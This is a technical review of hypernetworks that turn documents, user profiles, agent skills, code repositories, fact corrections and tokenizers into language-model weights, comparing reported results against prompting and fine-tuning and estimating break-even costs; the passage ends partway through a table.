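The 2WikiMultihopQA figures are in the paper's main text, and the tables for the two weaker results are in an appendix. On MultiFieldQA, Doc-to-LoRA reaches less than half the prompted score and does worse than distillation on 25 questions.

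What the model already knew probably contributed a lot to the strong result. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same three datasets without any document. It reached 59% of its score with the document in the prompt on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only 24% on MultiFieldQA and 33% on QASPER. If Gemma-2-2B has similar starting points, Doc-to-LoRA provides about two-thirds of the improvement from having the document on 2WikiMultihopQA and about a third on the other two. This estimate is rough because Gemma is a smaller model and probably knows less.

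The prompted scores are low too. With the document in its prompt, Gemma-2-2B has an F1 of 0.34 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so a relative score of 0.86 means an actual F1 of about 0.29.

On 2WikiMultihopQA and MultiFieldQA, the model did slightly better with both the adapter and the shortened document than with the shortened document alone. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the model relies on its weights when the answer has been cut off or is hard to find in a long prompt. A generated adapter might therefore still help when an operator can keep the text in the prompt.

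Results also depend on the base model. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-4B. With Mistral-7B, Doc-to-LoRA worked on short passages, but on long documents it scored about the same as the model with no document. The distilled adapters also failed on the long documents, so the hypernetwork is probably not the only cause, but the team has no explanation.

### An image in place of a text

Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork can read activations from a different model than the one that receives the adapter. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version that reads the activations of Gemma-3-4B, which can process both images and text, and generates adapters for Gemma-2-2B, which can process only text. Gemma-3-4B has more layers than Gemma-2-2B, so the program matches its first 26 layers with the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork only on text.

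At test time, the team gave Gemma-3-4B a photograph. The text-only model received the generated adapter and a prompt asking which of ten options, such as "church", "golf ball" and "parachute", was in the image. The text-only model chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

This probably works because Gemma-3-4B represents a picture of a church somewhat like a text about a church, so a hypernetwork trained on activations from text can process the picture too. The transfer is striking, but the ten classes look very different from one another, and choosing among them takes only about 3.3 bits of information. The test doesn't show whether the adapter also carries details, such as how many people are standing outside the church. Changing the reader made the system worse at its original task, lowering its relative score on SQuAD from 0.814 to 0.705.

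### How quickly does accuracy fall with length?

The best earlier evidence comes from *Generative Adapter* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a direct precursor of Doc-to-LoRA. The system adds up products of the document's activations to form an adapter for the attention output matrices. Chen and colleagues first trained it to reproduce and continue web texts, using a billion tokens, and then trained it on question answering and other tasks. To test it, they grouped SQuAD passages into contexts of increasing length and asked the same questions at each length. The table gives the F1 scores.

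| Average context length in tokens | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, text in prompt | 45.4 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B, generated adapter | 48.8 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, text in prompt | 64.8 | 55.4 | 25.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, generated adapter | 36.2 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Without any text, Mistral scores 10.8 and Llama 14.6, so the adapters help at every length. But the three cases where an adapter beats the prompt are misleading. Llama-2-7B has a 4,000-token window, and Chen and colleagues kept only the last 4,000 tokens of longer texts, so the prompt was missing about half of the passages at 8,000 tokens and about seven-eighths at 32,000.

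Mistral's low prompted score at 512 tokens is probably due to its long answers. Charakorn and colleagues found that Mistral with a SQuAD passage in its prompt has a recall of 0.919 but a precision of only 0.443, because it writes long answers even when told not to. Generative Adapter had learned to give short answers, which raised its F1 even though more of them were wrong.

The headline result in the paper's abstract is a 63.5% improvement over supervised fine-tuning on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, for contexts of 32,000 tokens. But the fine-tuned model had trained on questions about other articles and had never received the test articles. A model that also trained on the text of the test articles is a fairer comparison, and it scored 22.2, compared with 32.0 for the generated adapter. On SQuAD, a model trained the same way scored 30.0, slightly better than the adapter's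 28.0 at 32,000 tokens, even though it had to store all the test passages in one model.

Chen and colleagues also tried conversations, which averaged 2,500 tokens. On questions about what the speakers had said, F1 was 40.2 with the adapter, 66.0 with the conversation in the prompt and 8.1 with neither.

Liu and colleagues repeated the SQuAD length test with SHINE and found an even steeper fall. SHINE's F1 dropped from 53.4 at 512 tokens to 44.5 at 1,000 and 37.5 at 2,000, while Qwen3-8B with the text in its prompt stayed at about 85. SHINE was trained on texts of at most 1,150 tokens, which may explain some of the drop at 2,000 but not the drop at 1,000.

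### How do SHINE and CLIK compare?

The main test for SHINE was a conversation of 15 successive questions about a passage from MS MARCO. The model could refer to its own earlier answers but not to the passage. Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 55.6 for SHINE, 69.4 for prompting with the passage and 23.2 for the model without it, so the adapter provided 70% of the improvement that prompting did. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning scored 33.0 after 29 seconds of training on each passage. With more generated conversations and more passes over them, it reached 58.5, which is better than SHINE, but this took about three minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds for SHINE.

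The paper then compares SHINE with other methods on standard datasets:

| Dataset | No passage | Generative Adapter | SHINE | Passage in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 70.3 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 40.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 32.9 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE beats the model that has the text in its prompt. An adapter made from a text can't contain more information about it than the text does, so SHINE's lead must have another source. Liu and colleagues trained SHINE on the training sets of all four datasets, where it could learn the kinds of question asked and how to phrase the answers. The prompted model had no such training. This advantage presumably raises SHINE's other scores as well.

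The comparison with Generative Adapter isn't like for like either. In the SQuAD length test, its figures at all three lengths are identical to those Chen and colleagues published for Mistral-7B, while SHINE uses Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues also compare SHINE's 63.6 on SQuAD with scores of up to 59.4 for test-time training. Those scores come from another paper, which used Qwen-2.5-7B and stored 200 passages in one model, whereas SHINE generates a separate adapter for each passage.

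*Encode Once, Answer Many* has the best-controlled comparison so far. It retrains Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE with the same base model (Qwen3-4B), web texts and adapter size as its own system, CLIK. None of the three was trained on the test datasets. Some differences remain. For example, CLIK used about three times as much training compute as either of the other two. The table gives F1 when the prompt asks for only the answer.

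| Dataset | No passage | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK | Passage in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| DROP | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 37.1 |
| ROPES | 35.6 | 12.1 | 34.4 | 49.4 | 57.1 |
| HotpotQA | 20.7 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 65.2 |
| MuSiQue | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 15.5 | 10.2 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 47.5 |

CLIK is the best of the three on every dataset, but on average it provides only 39% of the improvement that comes from having the passage in the prompt. SHINE scores far lower on the multi-hop datasets than in its own paper. This fits the suspicion that training on those datasets had helped it a lot, though the base model is also smaller here.

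Doc-to-LoRA appears to do worse than a model with no passage on four of the six datasets. Answer length probably explains most of this again. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA reaches 42% of the prompted model's F1 but 88% of its recall. Charakorn and colleagues had the same problem with Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, and reported recall for both. Neither measure is entirely fair, because F1 penalises long correct answers and recall rewards a model for mentioning several possible answers.

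When the prompt doesn't ask for a short answer, every method has a low F1 score, and CLIK even scores higher than prompting on SQuAD (24.5 versus 22.6). The CLIK paper reasonably does not present this as evidence that its adapters are as good as having the passage.

### Which questions fail?

Adapters lose least on questions answered by a single fact from a short passage, and more when the answer combines several facts. On SQuAD, CLIK provides 56% of the improvement from having the passage, but only 23% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and 18% on HotpotQA, which requires facts from different paragraphs. Answer length doesn't explain the DROP result. Without an instruction to answer briefly, CLIK's recall on SQuAD is 86.6, close to the prompted model's 93.9, but on DROP it is 57.5 compared with 77.7.

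One plausible reason is that a model with the text in its prompt can refer back to it at every step, so it can find each touchdown in a match report and count them. An adapter has to encode all the touchdowns in its weights, and the hypernetwork generates those weights before anyone has asked for a count.

Adapted models often fail to recall even single facts when they can't guess them. The CLIK team made two copies of a passage, replaced one fact with a different invented value in each, and asked the model adapted to each copy the same question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with results for passages about entirely fictional people, organisations and places.

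| Method | Altered fact correct | Both copies correct | Facts about fictional subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in prompt | 93.8 | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| CLIK | 72.5 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| SHINE | 53.2 | 34.9 | 54.6 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 43.2 | 22.8 | 44.9 |

These are the most informative results on document questions, because the base model scores about 1% or less without the passage. They show that the adapters carry specific new facts, but the best of these systems still gets about three in ten such questions wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten for prompting. The errors can be plausible. For example, after internalising a passage about Super Bowl 50, the retrained Doc-to-LoRA gave the name of the American football championship game as "Super Bowl LVI".

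Turning a document into weights seems to preserve its general content better than its details. Liu and colleagues trained SHINE-R, the long-text version of SHINE, on texts of up to 18,000 tokens and tested it on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. On the five question-answering datasets, it provided only 16% to 34% of the improvement gained by putting the document in the prompt. On QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings, it provided 85%, scoring 19.9 compared with 22.4 for prompting and 4.8 for no document. Some of that improvement is probably easy to get, since a summary on the right topic can share many words with the reference. Liu and colleagues also found that SHINE gives better answers about texts that are shorter and easier for the base model to predict, whereas users have most to gain from internalising long, unfamiliar texts.

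### Does the exact wording survive?

A lawyer may need the exact words of a clause as well as its meaning. Question-answering scores are a poor measure of whether an adapter preserves wording, and some training methods do little to encourage this. The prompt used to generate CLIK's training answers included the instruction "Do not just copy words from the context," so an adapter can do very well in CLIK's training if it supports good paraphrases.

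Generative Adapter and SHINE did train on reproducing texts. Generative Adapter reports a perplexity of 1.75 on this task, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 57%. The figure for SHINE partway through pretraining is about 76%. Even at 76% per token, the chance of sampling 20 tokens in a row correctly is about 0.4%. Always choosing the most likely token would do better, but a long quotation would probably still contain mistakes.

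More training on reproducing texts is not enough to make an adapter useful, either. When Chen and colleagues trained only on that task, perplexity stayed at 1.75 for reproducing a text but rose from 7.40 to 34.34 for continuing one, which means the adapted model became much worse at ordinary prediction.

The difficulty is learning to encode an arbitrary text in an adapter's weights in a single pass, in a form from which the base model can recover it. The adapter has enough space, since a text of 1,000 tokens takes up roughly 5 kilobytes, while a SHINE adapter for it has 21.8 million entries, or about 44 megabytes at two bytes each.

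*Internalizer* (2026), which generates adapters for a model with 284 billion weights, directly tests how much of a document's wording an adapter stores. The adapted model predicts each token of the document in turn, and the paper compares its accuracy with that of the unmodified model on the same text. The comparison is essential because a large model can predict many of the words in a document it has never processed, so only the difference in accuracy can count as wording stored in the adapter.

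The test is still easier than reciting from memory, because the program supplies the correct preceding words at every step, even after the model makes a mistake. A longer passage can also contain many errors even when accuracy per token is high. If a model gets 99% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 100-token clause perfectly only about 37% of the time.

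## What else have language-model hypernetworks been used for?

Researchers have also used hypernetworks to correct single facts in a language model, adapt a model to its user, teach an agent a procedure, adapt a programming model to a code repository, and give a model a new tokenizer. Correcting facts is the oldest of these uses and has the most follow-up work.

### Correcting a single fact

A language model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the British prime minister. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* to explain what a correction should do. The edited model should answer "Boris Johnson", the right answer at the time, even when the question is rephrased as "Who is the UK PM?" Its answer to an unrelated question, such as which football team Messi plays for, should not change. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single corrected answer tends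 to overfit, so it often fails on both the rephrased question and the unrelated one.

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) presents KnowledgeEditor, a system meant to change one of a model's predictions while keeping all the others the same. Its hypernetwork rescales the gradient for the correction and outputs a shift to add to the model's weights. Mitchell and colleagues found that it failed on very large models.

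The MEND system also starts from the gradient. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the gradient has 100 million entries. Even a linear network that turned all of them into a rank-one edit would need two trillion weights.

MEND avoids this because the gradient for a single token is always a rank-one matrix. If u is the vector entering the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weight matrix is δuᵀ. The two vectors have only 20,000 entries between them and contain everything in the full gradient. MEND's hypernetwork reads u and δ, outputs altered versions ũ and δ̃, and changes the matrix to

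W′ = W − η δ̃ũᵀ

where η is a learned step size. For a sentence with several tokens, the program does this for each token and adds up the results. The hypernetwork starts out returning u and δ unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps, and training improves on them.

For example, let u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, 0), so the gradient has rows (3, 6) and (0, 0). Suppose the first input coordinate is active for any question about a politician and the second only for questions about the British prime minister. An ordinary gradient step would change the answers to both kinds of question. If the hypernetwork changes u to (0, 2), the edit has rows (0, 6) and (0, 0), and an input of (1, 0), which represents a question about another politician, gives the same output as before.

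The training loss rewards this kind of selectivity. Each training case has a correction, a rephrased question x′ with its answer y′, and an unrelated input z:

loss = c · [−log p(y′ | x′; W′)] + KL( p(· | z; W) ‖ p(· | z; W′) )

The first term is small when the correction carries over to the rephrased question, and the second is small when the unrelated answer stays the same. The constant c balances the two terms. MEND trained in less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion weights, and was the only method in the paper's experiments that could edit models of that size effectively. Unlike Doc-to-LoRA, MEND needs a backward pass through the base model for each correction.

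An operator usually has more than one fact to correct. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) ran MEND on 10,000 corrections at once by combining their gradients before passing them through the hypernetwork. This took 98 seconds on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. ROME, which optimises a separate edit for each fact, took 12.3 hours.

Fast editing is not much use if the edits damage each other, though. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that making many edits to a model causes both gradual and catastrophic forgetting. This is a problem for model editing in general, but there are reasons to expect it with MEND. Every edit has small side effects. If these point in random directions, the combined side effect of 10,000 edits is about 100 times as large as that of one edit, and if they all point the same way, it is 10,000 times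 as large. Making edits one after another adds a further problem, because the hypernetwork learned to transform the original model's gradients and soon receives those of a heavily edited model.

Later tests also used harder questions. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits that work on the original prompt can fail on naturally worded questions, in free-form answers and after a series of other edits. Some benchmarks test whether correcting one fact also changes the model's answers about facts that depend on it. For example, a model that has learned the name of a new prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to.

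*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) edits a language model's knowledge with a network that reads the name of a person or thing and outputs a replacement for the model's internal representation of it at one layer. The network isn't a hypernetwork in the strict sense, because the language model's weights don't change. For Llama-2-7B it takes up 64 megabytes, however many edits it contains. But the new facts are stored in the network, so adding more apparently requires more training.

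### Adapting a model to its user

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes Profile-to-PEFT. ("PEFT" stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, first summarises the user's history. The program adds the two past interactions most relevant to the current request, and a frozen embedding model turns this profile into one vector. A hypernetwork much like Text-to-LoRA's then generates a rank-8 adapter from the vector.

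The team tested the system on ten tasks, including tagging films, writing news headlines and paraphrasing tweets in the user's style. None of the test users were in the training data. In one version, the team picked these users at random, and in the other, it chose small, isolated groups with profiles unlike the rest. The table shows average accuracy on three classification tasks and average ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's own text, on six writing tasks.

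| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, dissimilar users | ROUGE-1, random users | ROUGE-1, dissimilar users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5 | 53.2 | 28.7 | 29.4 |
| One shared adapter | 52.2 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Profile in the prompt | 56.5 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 32.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5 | 57.5 | 31.0 | 33.4 |
| Adapter trained on the user's own history | 56.8 | 52.8 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
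| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0 | 58.1 | 32.2 | 32.6 |

Profile-to-PEFT does about as well as putting the user's full history in the prompt, and clearly better than a shared adapter. It also does better than putting the user's profile in the prompt, but less clearly. For random users, its lead in ROUGE-1 comes entirely from tweet paraphrasing, and the two methods have the same average on the other five writing tasks. On the tenth task, predicting the star rating a user would give a product, the adapter trained on the user's own history had the smallest error in both tests.

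The profiles behind the results in the table also include past interactions retrieved for each request, so they change from one request to the next. An operator who wants to generate one adapter per user and keep it could use the summary alone. For dissimilar users, this lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 56.2%, the same as putting the profile in the prompt.

It is not entirely clear how much of the gain comes from personalization. Accuracy fell to 53.5%, about the level of the shared adapter, with what the paper calls a "shuffled" profile, but only to 57.0% with a "random user profile". If the random profile belonged to a different user, most of the improvement over the shared adapter depends little on whose profile is used.

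The prompted models in this comparison had no training on the tasks, which puts them at a disadvantage. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by training an adapter that helps the model use examples in its prompt. The Google team wanted a system that could run on a phone. Their hypernetwork reuses the phone's own language model to turn pairs of requests and answers from the user into a vector, so the phone has less to store. Small networks then generate a rank-4 or rank-32 adapter for the attention matrices.

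The experiments used two Gemma models, one with one billion weights and the other with two billion, and compared the generated adapters with a shared adapter, the trained form of prompting and a separately trained adapter for each user. The generated adapters had the best or close to the best ROUGE-1 score in every comparison. On Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, they scored higher than the shared adapter for more than three-quarters of users in almost all configurations. None of the methods helped much with writing titles for academic papers.

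However, the ranking depends on the measure. Prompting was best at predicting the user's real text token by token but had the lowest ROUGE-1 score. Neither measure shows whether users would prefer the result.

Augenstein and colleagues expect their method to work badly for unusual users, because a hypernetwork can only draw on the kinds of people in its training data. They think such users would need ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues, however, found that generated adapters beat individually trained ones on average for their dissimilar users, in both classification and writing. But groups of profiles may be isolated mostly because their subjects are unusual, and a person who reads about rare topics can still write in an ordinary way.

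### Turning an agent's instructions into weights

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for example by searching the web or controlling a program. Developers often give agents "skills", which are written procedures for a type of task. The text of a skill usually stays in the agent's prompt at every step. *LatentSkill* (June 2026) replaces this text with an adapter generated by a hypernetwork.

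The hypernetwork, which has the same architecture as SHINE, takes a skill document as input and generates a rank-8 adapter for all seven matrix types in each layer of Qwen3-8B. It was first trained to reproduce and complete about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then trained on 737 demonstrations of eight skills by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to carry out tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The table gives success rates in percent for settings like those in training and for unfamiliar ones.

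| Method | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Skill in the prompt, plus a shared trained adapter | 45.0 | 47.8 |
| One trained adapter per skill | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| SHINE, trained on the same demonstrations | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 |

The advantage over putting the skill in the prompt was smaller on a set of question-answering tasks with a search tool, where 35.6% of answers were exact, compared with 32.6% when the skill was in the prompt.

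The household results are good, but the alternatives were weak. The separately trained adapters were trained on an average of fewer than 50 household demonstrations each, which is very little for ordinary fine-tuning. Prompting could probably do better too. In *vSFT*, a newer Qwen model of half the size reached 63.6% and 50.7% with detailed instructions and examples in its prompt and no skill document.

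### Stronger, weaker and combined skills

An operator can change the strength of a generated adapter by multiplying it by a number s, which makes the adapted matrix W + s(α/r)BA. *LatentSkill* tested nine values of s. In familiar settings, the success rate rose from 43.6% at s = 0 to 74.3% at s = 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at s = 1.2. In unfamiliar settings, it peaked at 70.9% at s = 0.5 and fell to 8.2% at s = 1.2, far below the rate without an adapter.

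So the scale works as a control, but only within a fairly narrow range, and increasing it doesn't always strengthen the skill. The best value also differs between tasks. In unfamiliar settings, using 0.6 for every task lowered the success rate on heating tasks by 21.7 percentage points compared with the best value for those tasks, though this is a difference of only five of 23 attempts. The main result for familiar settings is slightly optimistic because it is the highest score from this same test.

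Two skill adapters can be added, but skills often share material. Suppose each of two skill documents contains the same general advice g along with its own procedure, p₁ or p₂. If the hypernetwork turned each part into a separate change, adding the two adapters would give

(g + p₁) + (g + p₂) = 2g + p₁ + p₂

The general advice would count twice, and doubling the strength of an adapter can ruin it. The team therefore split the documents into parts, generated an adapter for each part and added the adapter for each shared part only once.

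They tested this on 31 lamp tasks by combining the skill for examining objects under a lamp with the skill for picking up and placing objects. The lamp skill alone succeeded 21 times. Simply adding the two adapters succeeded 20 times, and the version without duplicates succeeded 25 times. A single adapter generated from both documents joined succeeded 19 times.

These results fit the explanation, but four extra successes with a single pair of skills are weak evidence. In the paper's main results, LatentSkill succeeded on 24 lamp tasks out of the same total without combining skills. The paper's results for a single skill therefore differ by almost as much as the gain from combining two.

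### Learning from written feedback

*vSFT* (November 2026) generates a new adapter each time an agent fails. The name stands for "verbally supervised fine-tuning", but the feedback is written by a language model and nobody speaks to the agent. The process works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork reads the agent's instructions and some examples, and generates a first adapter.
2. The agent attempts the task.
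3. If it fails, a supervisor model reads the record of the attempt and writes a diagnosis and some reusable advice.
4. The hypernetwork reads the instructions, the examples and the most recent feedback, and generates an adapter that replaces the old one.
5. The agent tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

The hypernetwork generates each adapter from the full text, so it never has to interpret weights it generated earlier. Having to do so was the difficulty in CLIK's attempt to update an adapter during a conversation.

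The agent was Qwen3-4B, which also served as the supervisor in the basic version. The hypernetwork started with Doc-to-LoRA's architecture and trained weights. The team trained it further on successful attempts, with the feedback as input and the agent's actions as the target. The main comparison was with Reflexion, a 2023 method that runs the same loop but puts the feedback in the prompt. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, trains the agent on its own successes and failures beforehand. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a suitable product.

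| Method | Attempts allowed | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1 | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| vSFT | 1 | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| GRPO | 1 | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Reflexion | up to 10 | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| vSFT | up to 10 | 92.7 | 49.0 |

The comparison with Reflexion is the most informative because both methods had ten attempts and used written feedback. Reflexion's agent had no extra training, which explains part of the gap, but a fine-tuned agent using Reflexion still fell short, reaching 83.1% on ALFWorld. On tasks that both methods had failed at first, giving feedback through an adapter again led to more successes than giving the same feedback through the prompt.

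GRPO is far ahead of vSFT on the first attempt, but with nine attempts it reached 85.8% on ALFWorld, still below vSFT. However, the procedure depends on a reliable signal that an attempt has failed and on being able to start again. A simulated shop provides both, but an agent that buys the wrong product in a real shop may not get another try.

### Adapting to a code repository

A coding model working on a large project needs information about the project's functions and conventions. *Code2LoRA* takes a whole repository as input, up to 3 million tokens in the tests. A frozen embedding model turns each file into a vector, and *Code2LoRA* combines these into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The hypernetwork uses this vector to generate a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

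The model had to complete assertions, which are lines in a program's tests that state the expected result. In a test that adds 2 and 3, the model has to supply 5. The figures below are percentages of exact answers for Python repositories that the hypernetwork had not trained on. The first column is for one snapshot of each repository, the second is for each repository over its history of changes, and the third is also for histories of changes, but in repositories created after the cutoff for the training data.

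| Method | Snapshot | History | Newer repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repository information | 45.7 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 47.6 | 36.8 | 55.6 |
| One shared adapter | 47.4 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| Adapter generated from a snapshot | 63.8 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| Adapter updated with each change | – | 60.3 | 74.1 |

In the first column, the generated adapters score more than 16 points higher than the shared one. For repositories in the training set, they did slightly better than adapters trained separately for each repository (66.2% to 64.0%). In the other two columns, the gap between the generated and shared adapters nearly disappears. The shared adapter improved on the base model by less than 2 points in the snapshot test and by more than 23 in the history test, although the amount of training data was similar. The snapshot result may therefore be due as much to a poor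 shared adapter as to a good hypernetwork.

The last row of the table shows a version with a recurrent network, which takes a vector for each change to the repository and updates an internal state. The hypernetwork generates a new adapter from that state. This version has the best results in both columns, but it trained on 215,129 tasks, compared with 44,149 for the others, so some of its advantage could come from the extra data.

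A list of 2,048 numbers can't hold the details of millions of tokens of code, so the adapter probably carries general information such as the project's style and the libraries it uses. A developer would still need to put the relevant file in the prompt to get the exact name of a rarely used function. The paper notes that it tested only one small model, one programming language and one task, and that better retrieval might narrow the gap.

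### Replacing the tokenizer

Hypernetworks can also generate parts of a language model other than adapters. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) use one to generate an embedding table, the matrix that gives each token its starting vector. Many models have a second such table for scoring possible next tokens.

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and determines which rows the embedding table needs. Tokenizers designed mainly for English split other languages and code into more pieces, which makes processing slower and more expensive. Switching to a better tokenizer normally means training new embeddings, because the old table has no rows for the new tokens.

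The hypernetwork processes the new tokenizer's vocabulary one token at a time. The old tokenizer splits each new token into pieces that the model already has vectors for, and a small transformer combines these vectors into one. For example, if the old tokenizer splits the new token "function" into "func" and "tion", the hypernetwork takes the vectors for those two pieces and outputs the vector for "function".

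At each training step, the program builds a new tokenizer by collecting character sequences from a sample of text, adding random noise to their frequencies and keeping the highest-ranked ones. The loss is the language model's ordinary next-token loss, computed with the generated table. Before this, the hypernetwork is trained for 10,000 of its 200,000 steps to copy the original table. Copying is a reasonable way to start here because each token has exactly one original vector, whereas many different LoRA adapters can do the same job.

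The comparison method, FOCUS, sets a new token's vector to a weighted average of the vectors for tokens that both tokenizers share. The base model was Mistral-7B, and the table gives average scores on five English tests and on programming problems in five languages.

| Method | English tests, GPT-2's tokenizer | Programming, StarCoder's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 76.9 | 28.1 |
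| FOCUS | 55.6 | 13.3 |
| Hypernetwork | 73.0 | 23.2 |
| FOCUS, then training on 800 million tokens | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| Hypernetwork, then the same training | 74.9 | 27.6 |

The hypernetwork preserves most of the model's ability straight away, and brief further training recovers much of the rest. StarCoder's tokenizer also needs about 10% fewer tokens for code. The hypernetwork does less well with other languages. On a translated test of general knowledge, a Russian tokenizer cut token use by 47%, but accuracy fell from 49.9% to 35.1%.

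The same hypernetwork also worked on a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B without further training, though with some loss of quality. A language-model judge rated the fine-tuned model's conversations 7.33 out of 10 with its original tokenizer, 6.56 with the generated table and 5.03 with FOCUS.

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) improved the training by making the model with the new tokenizer imitate the original model instead of just predicting text. In one transfer, this raised accuracy on BoolQ, the yes/no reading test, from 67.5% to 74.0%. Imitating a full prediction helped Doc-to-LoRA's training in much the same way.

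### What the successful uses share

All these hypernetworks had plenty of similar training cases and an automatic way to score the result. Minixhofer and colleagues could generate as many tokenizers as they liked. *Code2LoRA* collected about 62,000 assertions with known answers from snapshots of 512 repositories. A user's history contains both requests and the user's replies. *LatentSkill* had demonstrations for only eight skills, but it could first train on 171,000 skill documents.

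MEND and the tokenizer hypernetwork also receive unusually helpful inputs. MEND receives a gradient, which is already a rough edit, and the tokenizer hypernetwork receives the vectors for the pieces of a token, which are a rough guide to the vector for the whole token. Both hypernetworks only have to improve a rough answer, which is much easier than generating weights from a text.

The hypernetworks that read profiles, skills and repositories must start from text, but their adapters mainly need to change how the model behaves and can work well without preserving every detail. This is an advantage over turning documents into weights, where a single wrong figure makes an answer wrong. Written safety policies are a promising input for the same reason, although an adapter that misses one exception in a policy could do real harm.

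Similar architectures work for several of these purposes, but the trained hypernetworks don't transfer as easily. When *vSFT* used Doc-to-LoRA's trained hypernetwork without further training, the agent's success rate was close to zero. After training on household tasks, the same hypernetwork was also better than prompting at making the model follow a required data format, which is unrelated to those tasks. It had apparently learned something more general about turning instructions into behaviour, which it had not learned from training on questions about documents.

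## When is a hypernetwork cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning?

Doc-to-LoRA takes less total compute than training a separate adapter for each document once there are several thousand documents. Prompting is harder to beat, because a server can process a document once and keep the result in memory. A generated adapter mainly saves memory compared with a cached prompt, and its answers are less accurate.

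### Breaking even with separate training

Let C_meta be the cost of meta-training, c_tune the cost of training one adapter in the ordinary way, and c_hyper the cost of generating one. For n cases, separate training costs n × c_tune and the hypernetwork costs C_meta + n × c_hyper. The two are equal when

n* = C_meta / (c_tune − c_hyper)

Charakorn and colleagues timed both methods on one H200 GPU with documents from 2WikiMultihopQA. Context distillation with 25 generated questions took about 465 seconds per document, and Doc-to-LoRA took 0.2 seconds. Assume that meta-training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.6 million GPU-seconds. Then

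n* = 3,600,000 / (465.5 − 0.2) ≈ 7,700 documents

The real run took about 960 GPU-hours, which gives 7,400 documents. This probably leaves out the cost of preparing the training data.

If generating an adapter took ten times as long, n* would rise by less than 1%. The other two quantities matter much more. Distillation with only five questions takes 73 seconds and scores slightly lower, and the hypernetwork needs about 50,000 documents to break even with it.

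Meta-training can also take far more compute. *Encode Once, Answer Many* reports 13,000 GPU-hours for its retrained Doc-to-LoRA and 39,100 for CLIK. If distilling a document still took 465 seconds, the break-even points would be about 100,000 and 300,000 documents. These estimates are rough because the base model is different and distillation times would differ too.

Not every user has to run meta-training. Sakana AI has released its code, and *vSFT* started from Doc-to-LoRA's trained weights, so one meta-training run can serve many users. A hypernetwork can also be worth using for its speed. Someone who uploads a contract to ask about it won't wait eight minutes for distillation, even if distillation would use less compute overall.

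### A cached prompt also needs only one reading

Prefix caching stores the document's keys and values after the first reading, so the base model doesn't have to process the document again for every question. A hypernetwork also has to read the document once and then generate the adapter.

The table shows measurements from *Encode Once, Answer Many* for Qwen3-4B with documents of 2,048 tokens. Of the two compression methods included, LLMLingua-2 shortens the text to a quarter of its length, and SnapKV keeps only the cached keys and values that seem most relevant to the current question. The third column is the delay before the model answers a further question about the same document. Throughput is for 32 simultaneous requests, each about a different document.

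| Method | One-time processing (ms) | Delay per further question (ms) | Stored per document (MiB) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
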